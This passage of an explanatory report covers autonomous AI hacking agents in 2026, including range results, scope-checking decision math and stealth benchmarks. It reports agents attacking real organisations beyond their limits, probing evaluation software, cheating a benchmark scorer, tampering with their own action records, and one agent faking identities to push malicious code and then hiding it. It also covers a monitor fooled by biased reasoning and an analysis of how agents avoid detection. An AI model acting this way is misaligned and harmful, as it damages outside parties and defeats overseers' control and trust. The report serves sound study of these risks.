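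GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. For the browser challenge, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from affecting the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary browser would have to combine the flaw Astra found with a second one to get through the sandbox.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions did not match the agents' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same success rate on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Human experts' expectations of difficulty are evidently a weak guide to what stops an agent, at least below the top difficulty level.

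Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model can reach Critical, a threshold in the company's safety framework, in two ways. It can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. FrontierCyber's harder challenges are closer to the first, and most of them remain unsolved. Zero Energy is closer to the second, and the Astra models solved it every time, though the targets were simulated and the router gave the models a head start.

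### What remains of the February claim

The International AI Safety Report's February 2026 claim was about reliability, so Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs in April did little to refute it. By December, two models had solved a harder network in all 23 of their completed runs. The best models can now complete long attack chains, at least on simulated networks where nobody responds to the attack.

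The December results also weaken one of the report's explanations, that agents fail to recover from simple errors without human help. An agent that spends 15 or 40 hours testing ideas about an unfamiliar system will be wrong many times, and the Astra models repaired their own tools and carried on. Much of GPT-6 Astra's work was probably still unnecessary, since it took nearly three times as long as its successor to reach the same goal.

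However, all 23 successes were on one network. In METR's records, repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so a perfect record on a single target is weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. GPT-6 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, but it failed in 41% of runs across Irregular's ten scenarios and on 62% of the products in FrontierCyber. An attacker with many possible victims could focus on the ones where the agent does well.

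Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He does not claim they could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

AISI has not yet published a range test in which an autonomous agent attempts a complete intrusion, from the open internet to stolen data, against people trying to stop it. It has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models so far. It expects to test other companies' models, which would show whether the ability is specific to the Astra models or common to the leading models of late 2026.

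## Misjudging the goal, the limits and whether the target is real

The agents that solved Zero Energy had an unusually clear task, to obtain one scrambled password. Most instructions are less clear. If Marlow Freight hires a security firm to find out whether an intruder could steal its payroll data, the firm's agent has to work out what it is supposed to do and what it is not allowed to do. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had overstepped their limits and targeted real organisations.

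### What an agent may be unsure about

The agent may misread what the operator wants. Marlow might want proof that one route to the payroll data exists, or a list of every weakness along the way. An agent that picks the wrong goal can do excellent work and still not produce what Marlow needs.

An agent may also misjudge when it has done enough. Incalmo's planner sometimes stopped after finding one important asset when more were within reach. An agent can instead keep going after it has met the objective, which costs money, risks damage and gives defenders more to notice.

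Scope means the systems and actions the person in charge has authorised. Suppose a password on Marlow's file server also opens a machine belonging to its outside accountants. The payroll data may well be there, but Marlow can't give permission to attack another company's computer. The agent can't tell from the login screen that the machine is out of scope.

Finally, the agent may be unable to distinguish a real target from a simulated one. Evaluators try to make their test networks look like working ones, and the agent receives both only as text.

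An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about another. It may know that a machine is real but wrongly think it is in scope, or know that a real attack would be forbidden but wrongly think that the machine is simulated. Criminals have no agreed scope to respect, so an agent that ignores limits does them little harm. It does harm them if it breaks into a different company called Marlow, or works for three days on a problem it has already solved.

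### When checking is worth the cost

Suppose an authorised tester's agent finds a machine that may or may not be in scope. Attacking it is worth +10 points if it is in scope and −20 if it isn't. Checking, for example by asking the client, settles the question but subtracts 2 points. Standing down is worth 0. The best choice depends on the agent's belief p, the probability it assigns to the machine being in scope.

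Attacking immediately is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average. Checking first is worth 10p − 2, because the agent then attacks only if the answer is yes.

| Belief that the machine is in scope | Attack now | Check first | Stand down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Checking is the best choice when the agent's belief is between 20% and 90%. Above 90%, the agent is so confident that checking seems a waste of money.

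If the evidence supports only 70% confidence but the agent is 95% confident, it skips the check and expects to gain 8.5. Its expected gain is really 1, compared with 5 if it had checked first. It also misses the one step that would have corrected its belief.

An agent should need more confidence to skip a check when it could lose more by attacking the wrong machine. If that loss is 200 instead of 20, the agent should check unless it is more than 99% sure it has the right machine.

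An agent may also skip the check because it gives too little weight to the harm of a wrong attack. If it scores a wrong attack as −1, attacking at once always looks better than checking, and it will decline to attack only if it is more than about 91% sure that the machine is out of scope. Its behavior looks just like that of the overconfident agent. To tell them apart, researchers can change the evidence and see whether the agent's actions change.

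If the agent has nobody to ask, it must either attack or stop. With the original numbers, it should attack if it is more than 67% sure. If it also expects a penalty of 5 for stopping, that threshold falls to 50%. A test that offers no way to ask and no acceptable way to stop therefore encourages riskier guesses.

### Forbidden shortcuts in AISI's tests

AISI has measured how often agents cheat in its capture-the-flag tasks, each of which has a defined scope and rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside the scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, each from 475 runs.

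| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring rows, but not the gap between the top and bottom rows. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter more.

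These rates are high for anyone planning to use such agents on a client's network. The five models averaged about 11% per run. At that rate, if runs were independent, a tester who ran an agent ten times would have a 69% chance of at least one attempt to overstep.

Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In the most persistent case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

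The definition covers both honest mistakes about scope and deliberate rule-breaking, so the rates don't show how common each was. When AISI later asked the models about their actions, the models called the actions wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway.

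The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents in the main intrusion ran an unreleased research model, and some ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

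OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the agents' attempts to find solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had learned how to produce the correct string for any of their tasks, but after reading the benchmark's published paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

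OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. Many agents misjudged how much they had to do and kept attacking for days after they had the correct string, which did not raise their score.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the shared message board soon took part. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions to deceive the automated scorer, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought the rules allowed their method.

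The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Agents responded to the limit in different ways. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued for the sake of the goal. Others called it unethical and refused to join. Another paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, OpenAI reports. In a scaffold with several agents, each one needs to know who can extend the scope. At Marlow, only the client can extend it, even if a helper agent sounds confident.

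### Three models and the question of what was real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts in these tests, which Irregular had built, said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the hidden string.

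Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the invented company's machines, found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued.

Claude Mythos 5 had doubts early on, when it planned to publish a malicious software package in a public library of code. It noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, because the date was 2026 and it did not recognise the issuer of the security certificates, which were genuine. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

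The third model, an unreleased research prototype, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then broke into a company's systems, which it took to be other contestants' systems. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

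Anthropic wrote in July that these cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the cases to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. A search of about 481 million transcripts also confirmed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

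### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, with internet access switched on so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

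That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. Much of the activity also came from one persistent agent, so these shares are a poor guide to how often it would happen again.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. When another user publicly challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to look innocent.

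That behaviour suggests the agent knew it was doing wrong, but it may instead have thought it was deceiving fictional people in a hacking contest and seen the deception as part of the game. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still mistook two unconnected developers for characters in the exercise because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. AISI says its evidence on what the agent believed is mixed.

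### How far the tests were to blame

The test set-ups contributed. Models from two companies attacked a real website because an invented target shared its name. OpenAI (2026) describes its own case, which also occurred in a test that Irregular had built and accidentally connected to the internet.

Impossible tasks contributed as well. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds.

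The wording of a limit may matter too. The prompts in Anthropic's cases said that the models had no internet access, which is a claim about the environment. A model that then found a working connection could reconcile it with the prompt by concluding that the internet was fake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, because these still apply if the connection works.

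Better prompts can greatly reduce out-of-scope attacks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than 1% as often when it added the software and standing instructions that its customers' coding agents use. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. Criminals write their own instructions and would have no reason to encourage this.

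Faulty tests can't explain everything, though. According to OpenAI, AISI had told its agents which networks were in scope and had named several systems that were not. The prompt did not say how the agents could use the open internet, but they would have had to read the task oddly to think it allowed them to pressure a stranger. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had also switched the internet on deliberately, so a false statement that there was none can't explain their behaviour.

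### What training rewarded

AI companies train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding success, which can also reward overstepping. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice website that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion.

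That is a correlation within one training run. Anthropic ran a more direct experiment, training one of its larger models on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations modelled partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies' systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

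The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but it does not show that such rewards caused Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic had for months been removing training environments that reward cheating, though it admits that some got through. It also investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more frequent, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it.

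Training also makes agents persistent, which is useful unless the task has no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more room to reason could be more likely to join the message board and the attack. So larger token budgets help agents finish long attack chains, but also give them more time to exhaust the permitted approaches.

In the decision example, removing the penalty for giving up raises the confidence an agent needs before it attacks. Anthropic tested whether permission to stop would help in practice by replaying the research prototype's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began where the target shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. When it began later, where the model had been debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns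 only 40% of the time. This suggests that permission to stop works best before the agent starts to justify continuing.

### How a correct doubt disappears

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident, without the rest of the record, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as evidence of a real system for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the output as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address the question.

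The doubt faded as the run continued. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, although much of the evidence it received in between suggested that real systems could be affected.

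Part of the cause seems to be that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. In another set of replays, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A scope statement at the start of such a run may have little influence by the end, so a scaffold would do better to repeat it before each risky step.

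Mythos 5 began with a correct doubt, dropped it, and interpreted later evidence to fit its new view. This differs from misreading one output and then building on the mistake. Checking is worth much less to an agent that behaves this way. In the decision example, a check at 70% confidence is worth 5 if the agent always accepts the answer. If it explains away half of the "out of scope" answers, the value falls to 2. If it explains away all of them, the value is −1, and the agent would do better to stand down.

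Unlike Mythos 5, the research prototype ran a series of tests to find out whether the internet was real. But it misread the results. Separate copies of the model read 66% of the evidence as signs of a real network, while the model in the run read only 31% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Biased reasoning can mislead overseers too. Anthropic later tested a new AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

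### Failing to understand a limit or disregarding it

Opus 4.7's behaviour comes closest to a plain misunderstanding, because it identified the company as real but concluded that it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues to the record that nobody had authorised the attack. Its actions depended on its conclusion about scope, but it almost never tried to check that conclusion. Clearer instructions should help a model like this.

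Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the out-of-bounds step about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. If the model had only been mistaken about its surroundings, it should have become more cautious.

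Yet the model did not ignore the limit completely. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. It behaved much like the agent in the decision example that counts harm to others as −1 and stops only when it is nearly certain that the target is off limits.

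Anthropic had seen signs of this before the incidents came to light. In its June assessment of Mythos 5, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of transgressing. A similar analysis of the incident found only weak signs that the model doubted its own claims about a simulation. The methods are new and can produce false readings, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

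The replay figures also need some caution. AI graders classified most of the answers, and another Claude model invented the tool output in the longer replays. Some replays started after the model had begun to overstep, which may partly explain why it continued. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. It was also investigating its own models, but has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

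The Hugging Face agents are the clearest case of agents disregarding a limit, since many of them described it correctly and crossed it anyway. They would have learned nothing new from clearer wording, but it might still have changed what they did, because Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder of its scope if it had just read it.

### Whether newer models judge better

In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign in July, but replays made it look more like luck. When the research prototype was replayed from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does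 not know which is more likely.

Later models did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic found that more training on how to behave well reduced such reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

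Progress has not been steady. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in AISI's study, but its successor, Mythos 5, committed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions on AISI's ranges. The two tests were very different, but the results fit AISI's view that greater capability does not by itself make a model behave better or worse. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier among its models.

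The 30% figure is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they were right. They may have judged the situation well, or they may share Mythos 5's bias and have been right by coincidence. Evaluators can't settle this by having agents attack real companies, so the only evidence from real targets comes from accidents.

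Tests could instead measure whether an agent checks before it does something harmful. At 70% confidence, checking is right whether the target turns out to be real or simulated, so a simulation can test for it fairly. Mythos 5 would have failed, because after it reached the internet it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The research prototype would have passed but then misread the results, so a useful test would also have to score what the agent does with them.

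## Why agents are noticed

Even criminals, who can ignore the limits an authorised tester has to respect, must avoid the people watching the network. If Marlow Freight's staff see an intruder on the file server, they can cut off its access long before it reaches the payroll data. Operational stealth means reaching an objective without attracting notice, revealing who is responsible or leaving avoidable traces. The few available measurements suggest that the agents of 2026 are much worse at stealth than at breaking in.

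### What stealth asks of an attacker

An attacker has to predict what a defender will see. When an agent tries the password from Marlow's web server on the file server, it adds only a line or two of output to its own record. Marlow's monitoring software may show a public web server logging in to an internal machine for the first time in three years. The same login from an administrator's laptop on a Monday morning would look ordinary. The attacker therefore needs to know what is normal on this network, as well as what the action does.

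To avoid being noticed, an attacker also has to avoid unnecessary actions. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of setting off an alert that someone follows up. An agent that needs 20 actions will avoid such an alert 82% of the time. But Singer and colleagues found that agents often waste actions. If 80% of this agent's actions are irrelevant, it takes 100 actions to do the same job, and its chance of avoiding an alert falls to 37%. Poor planning makes an agent easier to notice, even if every action it takes is harmless.

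Finally, stealth can mean giving up an option that would probably help. Suppose the agent at Marlow has a quiet route to the payroll data with a 60% chance of working. Scanning the whole network first would raise that to 70%, but with a 20% chance that someone notices the scan and shuts the agent out. The overall chance of success with the scan is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the agent should skip it. The scan is worth running only if the risk of detection is below about 14%. An agent that ignores the risk, or underestimates it at 5%, will run the scan anyway.

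### Alerts that cost the agent nothing

Most tests, like The Last Ones, don't penalise agents for making noise. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) reviewed other evaluations of hacking agents and concluded that they measure what an agent achieves but not how. Even Zero Energy had nobody to investigate alerts.

Training may have the same gap. If a training task has no defender, a scan that would set off fifty alerts earns the same reward as one that would set off none, and the noisier scan often finishes sooner. Dawson and Wood suggest this as a reason for agents' poor stealth but did not test it. Prompts, scaffolds and how agents search for solutions could also contribute.

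An agent can't easily learn stealth during an attack either, because it can't see what the defenders see. If Marlow's staff block a connection, the agent receives an error that a network fault could also have caused. If they watch the agent without intervening, it notices nothing unusual. After a hundred actions without trouble, it can't tell whether it has been careful, has been lucky or is being watched. Human intruders have the same problem, although some have worked in defence and know what the monitoring tools display.

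### Retries when someone may be watching

Retries greatly improve an agent's chances when failed attempts cost only time and tokens. They help less if each failure might reveal the intruder.

Suppose an attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender detects it with probability d, and detection ends the operation. Otherwise the agent tries again under the same conditions. Let S be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds. It can succeed at once, or it can fail unnoticed and be back where it started:

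S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table uses an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt. The last column shows its chance of completing five such steps in a row.

| Chance that a failed attempt is detected | Success at one step | Success at five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 58% |
| 20% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.2% |

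This mediocre agent always succeeds eventually when there is no defender, but it almost never completes five steps when a defender notices half of its failures. Results from a range without defenders therefore overstate the ability of agents that rely on persistence more than that of agents that get things right the first time.

An agent's odds of succeeding before it is noticed are p to (1 − p)d, where p is its chance of success per attempt and d is the chance that a failed attempt is noticed. Halving d through better stealth doubles those odds. At d = 0.5, an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts would need enough skill to succeed on 46% to get the same improvement.

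For methods that rarely work, such as guessing passwords, the attacker's odds of getting in before being noticed depend on the ratio between the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that defenders notice a failed one. If one guess in 10,000 succeeds and defenders notice one failure in 1,000, the attacker has only a 9% chance of getting in before being noticed, even though each guess seems almost free of risk.

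The formula can overstate the agent's chance of success because it keeps d constant, whereas the tenth failed login on an account usually looks more suspicious than the first. It can also understate that chance because it assumes that detection stops the attack immediately. If Marlow's staff read their alerts only in the morning, an agent that finishes overnight will already have stolen the payroll data.

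An attacker with many targets may not care about S at all. Each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever the value of d, so if an attacker detected at one company can just move on to another equally good one, the number of successes depends on p and the number of attempts the attacker can make. At p = 0.3, an agent that makes one attempt a minute will average 432 successes a day. A cautious agent that makes one attempt an hour will average about seven, although it succeeds against a larger share of its targets. In practice, detected attackers also lose accounts and servers, and victims warn others. But a criminal who will take any company's payroll data still has far less reason to be quiet than a spy who wants Marlow's.

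### StealthBench

Dawson and Wood, who have used autonomous agents against live targets in authorised tests, built StealthBench to measure how discreetly agents work. They began with 11 incidents in which agents found real flaws for bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, but handled the discovery badly. In one, an agent found a valid API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, and included it in a file it uploaded. The upload copied the key into the target's logs, and within hours the key no longer worked.

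The researchers based 14 tasks on these incidents, each a small web application with a flaw and a hidden string. An agent can complete each task discreetly or recklessly. To prove that it can alter accounts, for example, it might create a test account or change someone else's. The agent had up to 50 turns, and its prompt didn't mention stealth. Three AI models then read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had broken the task's stealth rules.

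In a July 2026 test of eight models, agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but only 43.8% of runs solved it without a stealth failure. More than a third of the successful runs therefore included a stealth failure.

| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Clean share of solved runs | Solved cleanly, all tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53.8% | 66% | 45% |
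| Kimi K3 | 92% | 52.5% | 57% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50.4% | 58% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41.1% | 63% | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40.0% | 85% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 35.7% | 61% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 34.8% | 55% | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 34.8% | 85% | 30% |

The last column weights every task equally, whereas the published scores give more weight to tasks with more valid runs. The number of valid runs varies because technical errors spoiled some runs and the researchers then ran more. Opus 4.8 had ten valid runs on each of the seven tasks it solved cleanly at least once, but only five to nine on each of the seven it never solved cleanly. Equal weighting lowers its score from 53.8% to 45%, barely ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

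A model can seem stealthier than it is if it fails the tasks that invite reckless solutions. So although 85% of Trinity and Nemotron's successes were clean, the two models may not be unusually careful. On one task, the agent had to receive a message from the target, and 70.4% of runs succeeded but none did so cleanly. On another, the agent had to demonstrate a flaw in an administration service, and 73.8% succeeded but only 6.6% were clean. Agents solved three other tasks more than 90% of the time, almost always cleanly, because the obvious solution was also discreet.

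The mistake with the uploaded key did not recur in a task built around the same kind of leak, which every model solved cleanly in every run. The researchers' original incidents are therefore a poor guide to which mistakes newer models will make.

### What the reckless agents did

In two runs on the administration service, agents exploited the same flaw in ways that would look different to a defender. Trinity created one ordinary test account, which was enough to prove the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol gave existing users administrator rights and then deleted all five accounts. At Marlow, Trinity's method might leave a single puzzling log entry, while after GPT-5.6 Sol's, staff would phone the help desk because they couldn't log in.

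Dawson and Wood examined eight reckless runs in which four models had written out some of their reasoning, to see how agents reached such decisions. They chose these runs because the reasoning was informative, so the sample can't show how common each pattern is.

Several agents recognised a defence but tried to get around it instead of changing course. When an application returned a message that an agent was sending too many requests, the agent interpreted it correctly, then looked for a way around the limit without considering whether it needed to send so many. An agent using Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but by this it meant saving its remaining requests for more attempts.

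Other agents kept going after they had succeeded. One obtained the hidden string with a harmless test, then altered an existing project to see whether another method also worked, although its instructions did not call for this.

Some agents lost track of whose accounts and systems they were using. One created disposable accounts for testing, then used real people's accounts because their identifiers were readily available. Another was unsure why a test had failed on a practice copy of a service, so it tried the test on the live service to find out. Dawson and Wood suggest that a scaffold should record who owns each account or machine and present low-impact options when the agent chooses its next action. This is similar to the external records that help agents plan, but each entry would also include ownership and possible damage.

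Agents also tended to stick with the first familiar technique that worked, putting their effort into it even when a less conspicuous one was available. The same model could therefore be discreet in one run and conspicuous in the next, depending on which technique it tried first.

### How much the scores can support

StealthBench had no defender, so it did not test whether monitoring software or a security team would have noticed the agent. It counted a stealth failure when at least two AI judges marked the agent as having broken a written rule. Some of the rules concern damage or untidy reports more than visibility. Only three of the 11 original incidents fall into the two categories that deal directly with alerts and unnecessary activity.

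No human expert has validated the verdicts of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. All three agreed on 87.9% of runs, which shows that they applied the rules consistently, but they could share the same mistakes. They were also among the eight models tested. Although they weren't told which model had produced a run, they may still have judged behaviour like their own more leniently.

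The neutral prompt is a bigger problem for applying these results to criminals. It asked the agent to find a flaw, demonstrate it and recover the string, and an authorised tester with those instructions has no obvious reason to hide. The scores therefore measure what models do by default, not what they can do when an operator asks them to avoid detection. Dawson and Wood write that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when explicitly told not to, but did not repeat their own tests with such instructions.

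The set-up also put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tools properly only with its reasoning switched off, so its low score is weak evidence of how it performs at full strength. Every command ended after 30 seconds, but some limits on requests lasted 60, so agents could not easily wait for them to expire. The researchers also left out Claude Opus 5, which refused the task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly failed to start.

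Even so, StealthBench is good evidence that an agent can be skilled at exploiting flaws without being discreet. Kimi K3 solved 92% of its runs and was reckless in 39% of them. The benchmark is much weaker evidence that these models cannot be discreet, since several of the reckless agents had a clean solution available.

### Evasion scores and the NCSC's judgement

Irregular has measured something closer to ability. Its set of 22 short, well-defined challenges includes a group called Evasion.

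| Group of challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's long attack scenarios, but its Evasion score was no higher. This suggests that stealth does not come automatically with general hacking skill.

The comparison covers only two models from one company, and Irregular does not describe the Evasion challenges. They might require an agent to get a program past security software, which is a narrower skill than crossing a company's network without attracting attention. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must be in the Evasion group because it had a perfect average in the other groups. Part of the shortfall in the Evasion average could therefore come from a few challenges that neither model can solve.

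According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said in December 2026 that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The results also don't show that such a team would have caught the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a team plenty of time to notice something.

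Haigh nevertheless advised companies to monitor their networks continuously, respond quickly to suspicious activity and be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running. He acknowledged that this advice was not new. It depends on attacks still producing activity that defenders can notice.

### Why ARTEX is loud

In a post of 24 November, the NCSC wrote that the agent frameworks attackers already use "trade stealth for speed". They generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The agency warned that this could change if developers design later frameworks for stealth.

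Much of ARTEX's noise comes from its design. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis of the framework, explains that a planning agent reads a shared database of the operation's findings and issues short attack instructions. Worker agents carry these out in parallel and write their results back, which prompts the planner to issue more. When a worker gets in somewhere, ARTEX immediately sends more agents to begin the next stage, so traffic surges just as the intrusion progresses.

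Microsoft considers these machine-speed bursts the most reliable sign of ARTEX. The framework doesn't disguise its activity by default, although operators can and do change details such as its network addresses. These changes can defeat simple filters that look for a known address or a fixed piece of text, but they do little to hide hundreds of varied requests, rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages of an attack.

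The FBI's alert of 13 November gives defenders similar advice. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to passwords or privileges, and large data transfers among the signs to watch for. The alert does not independently confirm what Microsoft saw, because it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

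### The ConnectWise campaign

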